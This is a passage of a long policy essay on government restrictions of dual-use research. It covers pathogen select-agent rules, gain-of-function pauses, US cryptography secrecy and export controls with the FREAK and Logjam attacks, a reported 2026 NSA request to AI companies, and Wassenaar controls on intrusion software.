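At the end of 2002, officials expected the new regulation to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in 2003, as Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents*. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, had 230 registered organisations. The forecast may have been too high, and officials have since changed the list of regulated agents, but many laboratories also got rid of their samples.

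### Papers per million dollars

The most thorough measurement of the rules' burden on research is a 2010 study by M. B. Dias and colleagues, led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University. The team compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after 2002, looking at how many there were, who wrote them and which organisations worked together. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also divided the number of papers by American research funding to estimate how much research each dollar bought. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the averages in its *News Scan* (2010).

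| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (select agent) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (select agent) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The team concluded that select agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. That estimate does not adjust for cost increases unrelated to the select agent rules. The cost per paper also rose by half for *Klebsiella*, which the rules do not cover. Dividing by 1.5 to adjust for this leaves anthrax research about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola research about 1.5 times as expensive.

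Casman told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some scientists she interviewed said paperwork had doubled the time their work took and research money was paying for cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she had needed about a month in 1998 to get clearance for a maximum-security laboratory. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where the training took place.

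But the same study also found that after 2002 scientists published more papers a year on both select agents, more people wrote them, and new authors entered the field faster. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. The team had expected research to concentrate in a few institutions that controlled access to the germs, but that did not happen. Authors did leave the field more often than before, which was not true of *Klebsiella* researchers.

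Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not need live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules hardly applied to that anthrax work, so the decline may be a chilling effect, though the study could not show why it happened.

### Whether the money explains the fall

The surge in funding would probably have reduced the number of papers per dollar for a while even without any new rules. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Lab, Suspicion Spreads* reported that bioterrorism funding at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, would rise about 32-fold, from $52.8 million to a projected $1.7 billion in 2003. Labs spend new money first on buildings, equipment and training, and the papers come years later. Some of the money also pays for vaccines and detectors, which may produce few papers.

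The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate the two explanations, because *Klebsiella* researchers had neither new security rules nor a comparable increase in funding. It corrects only for trends that affected microbiology in general. It is also unclear why the cost of papers rose much more for anthrax than for Ebola, since both select agents came under the same laws. Anthrax may have received more of the new money because of the letters, or the rules may have changed Ebola work less because it already took place in a few maximum-security laboratories. The team admitted that it could not match funding to particular papers.

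Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, whose work the National Academies cite, counted papers on two strains of the anthrax bacterium, only one of them a select agent. They found significantly more on the unlisted strain. But unlisted strains are usually safer to handle, so many laboratories would prefer them even without the rules.

The interviews are better evidence that the rules raised costs, because a funding surge does not lengthen background checks or require scientists to fill in forms. The rules therefore account for some of the increase, but nobody can say how much. For anthrax, the fivefold increase is better treated as an upper limit on the rules' effect than as an estimate of it.

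The burden claim is true here, but research output did not fall as costs rose. If anthrax funding rose from $1 million to $10 million (invented figures), output at the rates in the table would rise from 17 papers to 30, even though each paper cost almost six times as much. In the formula from the worked example, *r* (the cut in cooperative output) was negative for the rules and the money together, because output grew. The rules alone may still have reduced output, since the same money would have bought more research without them.

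Barbara Johnson, then president of the American Biological Safety Association, had predicted this, telling Popular Science that any initial drop in research would reverse dramatically once the bioterrorism money arrived. A government can thus impose a costly rule on its own scientists without falling behind, if it is willing to fund their work. Funding can compensate for rules about how scientists work, but not for a ban on the work itself.

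Counts of papers also miss some of the losses. Berger and colleagues interviewed people in universities, companies and public health laboratories, and heard that some institutions had taken fewer visiting scientists and trainees to save on security checks. They also heard that other institutions had stopped select agent research, and that some scientists had moved to pathogens not on the list. They interviewed too few people to show how common any of this was, and found little or no numerical data on such indirect effects.

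### Two prosecutions and the destroyed collections

In July 2002 Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, became the first person to face charges under the PATRIOT Act's rule on possession. He had kept two tissue samples from a cow that had died of anthrax decades earlier, which he found while clearing out a laboratory freezer that had broken the previous October. University officials said the head of department had ordered the samples destroyed, but Foral said he never received the order. Prosecutors pointed out that he had never worked on anthrax and had no plans to. They agreed not to try him if he completed a diversion programme, according to CBS News' *Anthrax In Campus Lab*. He did community service, and border officials later detained him because his name was on a watch list.

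The case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, is more famous but less informative about the select agent rules. In January 2003 he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing, and FBI agents arrived within hours. He then told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges, many of them about payments from drug companies that he had kept from his university. The jury convicted him on 47, according to *United States v. Butler* (2005), the Fifth Circuit ruling that upheld the verdict. Forty-four of those convictions concerned his contracts, and three concerned a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the plague charges. He received two years in prison.

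Brickley noted in *Of Cuffs and Custodians* that the first indictment did not accuse Butler of breaking the new select agent regulations. His conviction therefore shows little about how those rules treated scientists who obeyed them. But four Nobel laureates warned that the prosecution would intimidate "precisely the scientists we need most", according to The Scientist's *Nobel laureates declare support for Butler*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler* (2006) criticises the prosecution as heavy-handed and quotes the sentencing judge's remark that Butler's research had helped to save millions of lives.

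The number of authors grew, so if fear drove people out of the field, the money attracted more than enough to replace them. The chilling effect is easier to see in the samples scientists destroyed. Universities in Iowa and Texas destroyed collections of hundreds of anthrax strains that had taken decades to assemble. John Collier, a leading anthrax researcher at Harvard, destroyed his only strain. Hospital laboratories that could not afford to ship a select agent legally began routinely destroying new samples, which left researchers with fewer recent strains to study. Investigators trace an attack by comparing its germs with as many known strains as possible, so the losses also made attackers harder to catch.

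This destruction had causes other than the rules. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, shortly before the PATRIOT Act became law, because the attacks had made anthrax alarming to own. Some universities also went further than the law required. Administrators at Oklahoma State repeatedly questioned a microbiologist about a harmless strain that farmers could buy to vaccinate cattle. Glenn Songer at the University of Arizona received the same strain and kept it in his family's freezer for weeks because he feared that his university would destroy it before learning what it was.

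Inspectors could add to the burden in a similar way. Casman complained that scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved microbes between containers in the same laboratory. A government committee later pointed out that the regulations required such measurements for toxins but not for living microbes, and asked the programme to ensure inspectors did not demand them. Clearer instructions could remove such burdens without weakening the rule.

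### The Army laboratory

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters. He was an anthrax vaccine researcher who had worked for about thirty years at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. The FBI also cited other evidence, including his unusual hours in the laboratory. It had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated.

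If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the authorised scientists, working in a government laboratory. The asymmetry argument assumes that a government can tell, before a crime, who will obey the rules and who won't, and with insiders it often cannot.

The Army's defensive research was legal and not covert, and federal laboratories must register under the select agent rules, as universities do. Federal laboratories made up 13% of registered organisations in 2024. Hensley added that the Army also imposes its own requirements. The case therefore differs from the Soviet programme, but both show that a state can be the source of the danger. A rule that covered only universities would not have applied to the Army's programme.

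The rules in force in 2001 did little to guard against a trusted employee because they focused on transfers. After the FBI named Ivins, officials debated how to judge whether people with access were reliable, and Berger and colleagues count his case among the events that led to further changes in the regulations. Inventories help less because a thief can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more, leaving the number of vials unchanged. The same government committee acknowledged that vial counts cannot prove or disprove a theft.

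The surge in funding may have increased the insider risk by bringing in more people. In 2024 the programme had 8,902 people with active security assessments, refused access to 18 and recorded no thefts. These figures could mean that the rules deter thieves or that few people try to steal pathogens.

The 1995 plague case that led to the first law is more informative about outsiders. Harris, the man from Aryan Nations, had needed a legitimate supplier. A rule that makes suppliers check their customers can obstruct someone like him, so the claim that such rules have no effect on outsiders is too strong. But supplier checks leave other routes open, because anthrax occurs naturally in soil and laboratories can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA. The programme covers whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal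 review. Officials also do not know of every sample in the country. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a training company's summary of a recent official notice, reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003.

American law does not govern laboratories abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* concluded that without international harmonisation the United States could deal with only part of the threat. Some harmonisation did follow. Hensley found that other countries had adopted similar laws, which slowed her own research. Her laboratory spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier, because the sample was in Germany.

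### Pauses on gain-of-function research

The select agent rules made research slower and more expensive, but seldom forbade it. Restrictions on gain-of-function research come closer to a ban. Such research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how a natural strain might become more dangerous. It became controversial in 2011, when NIH-funded teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

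In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work, including those who were privately funded, to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and the agency later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals before funding.

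President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 covered more kinds of microbe. It directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. It also directed them to end funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the new policy could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

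| Who does the work | Select agent rules | Pause of 2014 to 2017 | Executive order of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists with federal grants | Must register | No new funding; request to stop current work | Suspension until a new policy |
| Private laboratories in the United States | Must register | Voluntary request only | No direct ban; officials to propose controls |
| Foreign laboratories | Outside American law | Affected only through American funding | End of American funding in some countries |
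| American defence laboratories | Must register | Covered, with possible exceptions for national security | Covered if federally funded; agencies must report exceptions |

Funding gave the government influence over some laboratories abroad, including the one in Rotterdam, but not over laboratories that had other money, such as the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, which had published experiments with hybrid bird flu viruses in 2013. To that extent the pause supports the asymmetry argument, since it stopped people who depended on American grants and left others free to continue. The pause also allowed an exempt programme in principle, because the head of a funding agency could let work proceed if national security urgently required it.

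Fewer American experiments could still have made the world safer if the main danger was an accident. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1% chance a year of releasing an altered virus. If six stop, the combined risk falls from about 1% to about 0.4%, even though the other four ignore the rule. But if all six projects move to laboratories with twice the accident risk, the combined risk rises to about 1.6%, and the rule does harm. At that level of risk, the rule makes people safer only if fewer than three of the six projects move.

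There is little evidence on how often restricted research moves abroad. Some people who spoke to Berger and colleagues feared that biosecurity rules would lead American specialists to take their skills to foreign institutions and would shift the balance of power towards hostile states. The study did not count how many specialists had left.

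## Government control of cryptography research

Cryptography is the study of ciphers, which keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Governments employed most of its leading researchers until the 1970s, when university scientists took up the subject and the United States tried to restrain them. The agency most involved was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Its own research was exempt from the restrictions. Britain also kept its best cryptographers inside a secret agency, and they were the first to make the most important discovery in modern cryptography.

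### A discovery made twice

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a key beforehand, and an army with thousands of radios had to distribute and guard many keys. In January 1970, James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report that sharing a key beforehand was in principle unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key, which anyone could use to lock a message, and keep a second key private to unlock it. Ellis could not find a mathematical function that would do this in practice.

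Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. It relied on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. A few weeks later his colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. GCHQ told the NSA about this work but did not use it, partly because computers were too slow.

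Civilian researchers soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published Williamson's method in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976, without knowing of his work. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a more general form of Cocks's cipher.

A toy version of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and recovers the 4 as the remainder. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, so real keys use primes about 300 digits long.

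GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, long after it had lost its lead. Cocks had been about three and a half years ahead of RSA, and Williamson less than three years ahead of Diffie and Hellman. Some secret leads last longer, as with differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts slightly different messages. IBM's cipher designers and the NSA knew of the method by 1974. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the agency, and academics did not publish the method until about 1990.

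These discoveries owed very little to open research, because there was hardly any. In the formula from the worked example, *σ* was close to zero, so a rule that slowed universities would not have slowed GCHQ. It would have slowed the Soviet weapons programme, which followed Western biology closely. The effect of slower open research on a secret programme therefore depends on the field and on whether secret or open research is ahead.

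### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep an invention secret even if a private citizen made it with private money. The Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to tell no one. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison.

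In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device developed through federally funded research. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler that he and three partners hoped to sell to the public. Both men protested publicly. The government cancelled Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error.

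About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists collects. The orders cover every kind of technology, and many concern government-funded inventions, so the total does not measure the burden on independent researchers.

The law applies only to people who apply for an American patent. The Patent Office never learns about someone who posts a design for free, or about a foreign spy. The law also works badly when an invention is already known abroad. In 1987 the Army obtained an order covering a method of proving one's identity, invented by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government soon withdrew the order.

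Scientists who did not want patents faced a vaguer threat. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who wrote as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Hellman was due to attend a conference that autumn with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented their papers while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted no one. The warning had a mild chilling effect, since the results came out anyway, but it affected people whose work was probably lawful.

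American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone produces them, but Congress never passed a comparable law for ciphers. Inman asked academics to cooperate instead. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send papers to the NSA before publication, and that the agency be free to suggest changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

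This arrangement depended on the cooperation of everyone who handled a paper. In 1989 the NSA objected to Xerox publishing a paper on new ciphers that Merkle had written there, and the company held it back. Someone with a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet, where anyone could read it, including the foreign governments that worried the NSA.

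### Software as a munition

Export law affected far more people. The United States listed encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, so companies selling strong encryption abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. In the early 1990s the department readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits, which allows roughly 1.1 trillion keys.

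Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Trying every key of the stronger version would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as much work.

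The rules did not stop people who were willing to ignore them. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it free in June 1991. Others put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Printed matter needed no licence, so a foreign reader could legally buy the book, scan its pages and rebuild the program.

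The State Department drew the same distinction for Phil Karn, an engineer who asked about exporting a cryptography textbook. He could export the book, but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. Companies had to follow this rule, but an intelligence service could get around it by having someone type in the code from the book.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but give the government a spare key for use under a court order. Opponents made a version of the asymmetry argument, that criminals would buy some other product and only the law-abiding would use telephones whose calls the police could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could make the spare key useless while keeping the encryption. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

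### Bernstein and Junger

Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence to publish source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The courts ruled more narrowly than campaigners often suggest when they cite the cases as having settled that code is free speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle. The State Department told him in the early 1990s that he would need a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She struck down the licensing rules that applied to him that December, and the rules that replaced them in 1997.

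In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the trial judge's ruling by two votes to one. The majority found that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they required official permission before publication. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no review by a court. But the judges confined their ruling to source code that scientists use to express ideas, and did not decide that all software is speech. Their opinion, the best-known ruling in the dispute, is not binding, because the full court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

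Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which by then ran the export controls on encryption, told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but that four of his five programs needed one. A district judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly a device for making a computer do something.

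The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may regulate code, because it also makes computers do things, if the rule serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. The court did not strike down the export rules. They had changed three months earlier, so it sent the case back for a judge to consider the new version.

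Neither case prevents an American government from restricting the publication of dangerous code. Both suggest that it would need to show a court a real danger, and that a licensing office with no deadlines or judicial review would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Why the government gave way

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control at the end of 1996. In January 2000, new rules allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few countries after a single technical review. Programmers who published their source code only had to notify the government.

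The lawsuits contributed to this, but commerce probably mattered more. Online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who could offer it. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The permitted ciphers were also proving too weak. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke the 56-bit federal standard in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

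This is good evidence for the burden claim. It also gives some support to Kurzweil's fear that restricted work moves elsewhere, though the count of foreign products does not show how many would have existed without the American rules. By October 2000 foreign expertise was strong enough that the United States chose a Belgian design for its next encryption standard in an open competition.

The claim that export controls had no effect is harder to defend. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for several years foreign users of American software got weak encryption, including some criminals and officials of hostile states. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the controls had helped American intelligence and recommended relaxing them gradually instead of abolishing them. The controls didn't stop determined people from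 obtaining strong ciphers, but they probably slowed their spread among everyone else.

### Weak ciphers fifteen years later

The export rules also left a weakness in American systems. Web servers had to communicate with foreign browsers, so their software included export-grade ciphers as an option. Many administrators never removed them after the rules changed. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker could force modern browsers to use them.

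*A Messy State of the Union*, by Benjamin Beurdouche and colleagues, describes the FREAK attack. The attacker sits between a browser and a server, for instance on a shared wireless network. When the browser requests ordinary RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to the export version. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker then factors the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can read or alter the traffic. Many servers reused the same weak key for days or longer, so factoring one key could expose many visitors. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

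Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, was a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman key agreement method. The method uses a large public prime, and most of the work of breaking a conversation depends only on that prime. Among the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about a minute.

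| Attack | Export-grade key | Effort to break it in 2015 | Servers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA | About 7 hours and $100 | 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted; 9.6% of those among the million most popular sites |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | One week for each prime, then about a minute for each connection | 3.4% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted; 8.4% of those among the million most popular sites |

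Adrian and colleagues also considered 1024-bit primes, which had nothing to do with export rules. They estimated that a state had the resources to do the calculation for one such prime, and that breaking the most common one would let it eavesdrop on 18% of popular secure websites. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken such a prime, but did not prove it.

The percentages measure exposure, not damage, since an attacker also needed a suitable position on the network and, for FREAK, a faulty browser. There is no public evidence of mass theft by either method. The rules were also not the only cause, because better maintenance would have removed the old ciphers years earlier. But the two attacks support the net-harm claim. The government had weakened encryption to read foreigners' messages, and fifteen years after it stopped, the same weakness left Americans vulnerable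 to attackers with only $100 to spend.

### The reported request to AI companies

In late 2026 the NSA again took an interest in civilian cryptography, this time because of AI. Official statements and press reports support different parts of this account.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in current use. The offices judged that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to those ciphers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards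 to keep their models from helping anyone attack widely used ciphers.

Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected ciphers or said how serious the weaknesses are. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They are also separate from the theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind some of those standards that Anthropic described in papers published on 30 November.

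The request to stop research is less certain. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper did not name its sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The news site Axios also cited unnamed sources when it reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It was unclear whether all of them had done so.

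The joint statement does not mention a request. Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break encryption. That would fit with an NSA request, but Chen may have acted on his own judgement.

On 8 December the agency disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). An agency could ask for a pause on one subject without slowing AI in general, so the response does not settle whether it made such a request.

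| Point | Status by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies found weaknesses in ciphers now in use and told the government | Confirmed by the companies and federal agencies |
| The companies restricted access and withheld their methods | Stated by the companies |
| The NSA asked for a pause and a small supervised team | Reported from unnamed sources; the agency did not say |
| The companies complied | Unknown |
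| Which ciphers are weak, and how weak | Undisclosed |

### Buying time

The best reason for a pause is that replacing ciphers takes time, so defenders couldn't quickly patch their systems if someone discovered a practical attack before the changeover. Companies must find every place where their systems use an old cipher, change the software and check that everything still communicates. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their changeover to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA has urged operators of national security systems to move faster ahead of a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

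Delay also matters for messages that people have already sent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca gives a test for this danger. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the cipher and *z* the years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret.

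In a hypothetical case, messages must stay secret for five years, replacing the old cipher takes two, and an adversary will break it in four. The adversary can then read messages from the past year and the two years of the changeover while they still need to be secret. If a pause delays the break by two years, only messages from the second year of the changeover are exposed.

A pause delays the breaking of encryption only if the adversary depends on the companies' work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal it. He also reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. If that is right, an adversary could gain a great deal by stealing an attack that only a few companies can afford to develop. Secrecy offers some protection against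 this theft, but a pause would prevent it as long as the companies had not yet developed the attack.

### The case against a pause

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that discoveries should be disclosed carefully but not slowed down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and accepts that they may need time to fix a system before they announce its weakness. But she points out that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If friendly researchers stop trying, users may go on trusting a cipher that an enemy can already read. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

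Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument, have an interest in continuing their research. But the history of the field supports her argument about rediscovery. Stanford and MIT researchers took about three years to match GCHQ without its help. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within what they call "recent months". They may not have found the same ones, but it would be unwise to assume that a capable foreign laboratory is many years behind.

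Supporters of a pause can also draw on this history. A head start of three years, or even one, would be valuable if defenders used it to replace their ciphers. Even if a rival will eventually rediscover an attack, that is no reason to hasten the rediscovery. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how long a rival would take to find the attack compared with how long defenders would take to replace their ciphers, and outsiders know neither figure.

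FREAK and Logjam suggest the changeover will be slow for some users. Many servers still accepted export ciphers fifteen years after the law stopped requiring them. A short pause might protect banks, large technology companies and government networks, but it would do little for an organisation that ignores warnings.

The companies' existing measures, restricting access and withholding methods, are an alternative to a pause. They reduce spillover while the companies continue to learn which ciphers are weak, a combination that widened the lead in the worked example. That advantage depends on security, because a spy who stole the model itself might be able to repeat the research.

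A pause would also leave the NSA's own research untouched. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported that the agency had spent months using AI to test encryption standards and had closely guarded the results. This work is legal, and supporters can argue that a codebreaking agency is better equipped than a company to keep such secrets. But the NSA benefits from weaknesses in foreign systems and is also responsible for repairing American ones. Documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that it had promoted a federal standard for random numbers with a backdoor. Yet in 2026 it publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable ciphers, which an agency that only wanted to exploit them would not do.

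VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's approach to the encryption problem. If his account is accurate, affected researchers have less protection than Bernstein and Junger, who received written decisions under published rules and could challenge them in court.

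## Hacking tools and the criminals who use them

By 2000 the United States had largely stopped licensing the export of encryption software. In 2013 it agreed with other governments to license exports of tools for breaking into computers. Criminals use these tools, but so do spies, police forces and the specialists banks hire to test their defences. Hacking is therefore a good test of the part of the asymmetry argument about criminals. By late 2026 many of these criminals were also using AI.

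### A definition that covered researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It had 41 member states in 2015, according to the law firm Steptoe. They included the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China or Israel. The members agree on a list of goods, then each writes the list into its own law and decides which exports to license.

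In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added internet monitoring centres and tools for "intrusion software" to their export control list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* identifies the target as spyware. European companies had been selling it to governments that used it against dissidents, so the controls were aimed at repressive states more than at criminals.

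To meet the definition, software had to be able to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that the program carried out instructions from outside.

Commercial spyware does all this, but so does much of the code that security researchers write. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, often proves that it matters by writing code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. Many exploits defeat a protection and make the target run outside instructions, which is enough to meet the definition.

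The members controlled the products that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not count as an exporter. According to The Government Contractor, American officials counted penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks, among the controlled items. The control on knowledge was the greater worry for individuals. A researcher in Berlin who emailed a company in California to explain how to exploit its product might be exporting controlled technology.

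Published material was exempt from licensing, so a researcher could post an exploit online for everyone, including criminals, but might need a licence to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw.

### The American draft and its critics

The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014. The US Commerce Department published its version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. The rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and left few of the usual exceptions, as ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* explains. Applicants would also have had to send a letter describing what their product could do. The bureau intended to refuse most applications for products with exploits for flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

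A company with engineers in several countries might have needed licences for its own staff to discuss an exploit. American export law can also treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same building as an export.

Export Law Blog complained that the bureau had adopted an overly broad definition without clarifying it, and Steptoe warned that the burden on companies might be prohibitive. Google told the bureau that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, and argued that nobody should need one to report a flaw. Even Privacy International, which supported controls on spyware, thought the draft lacked clear protections for research. The bureau never put the draft into force.

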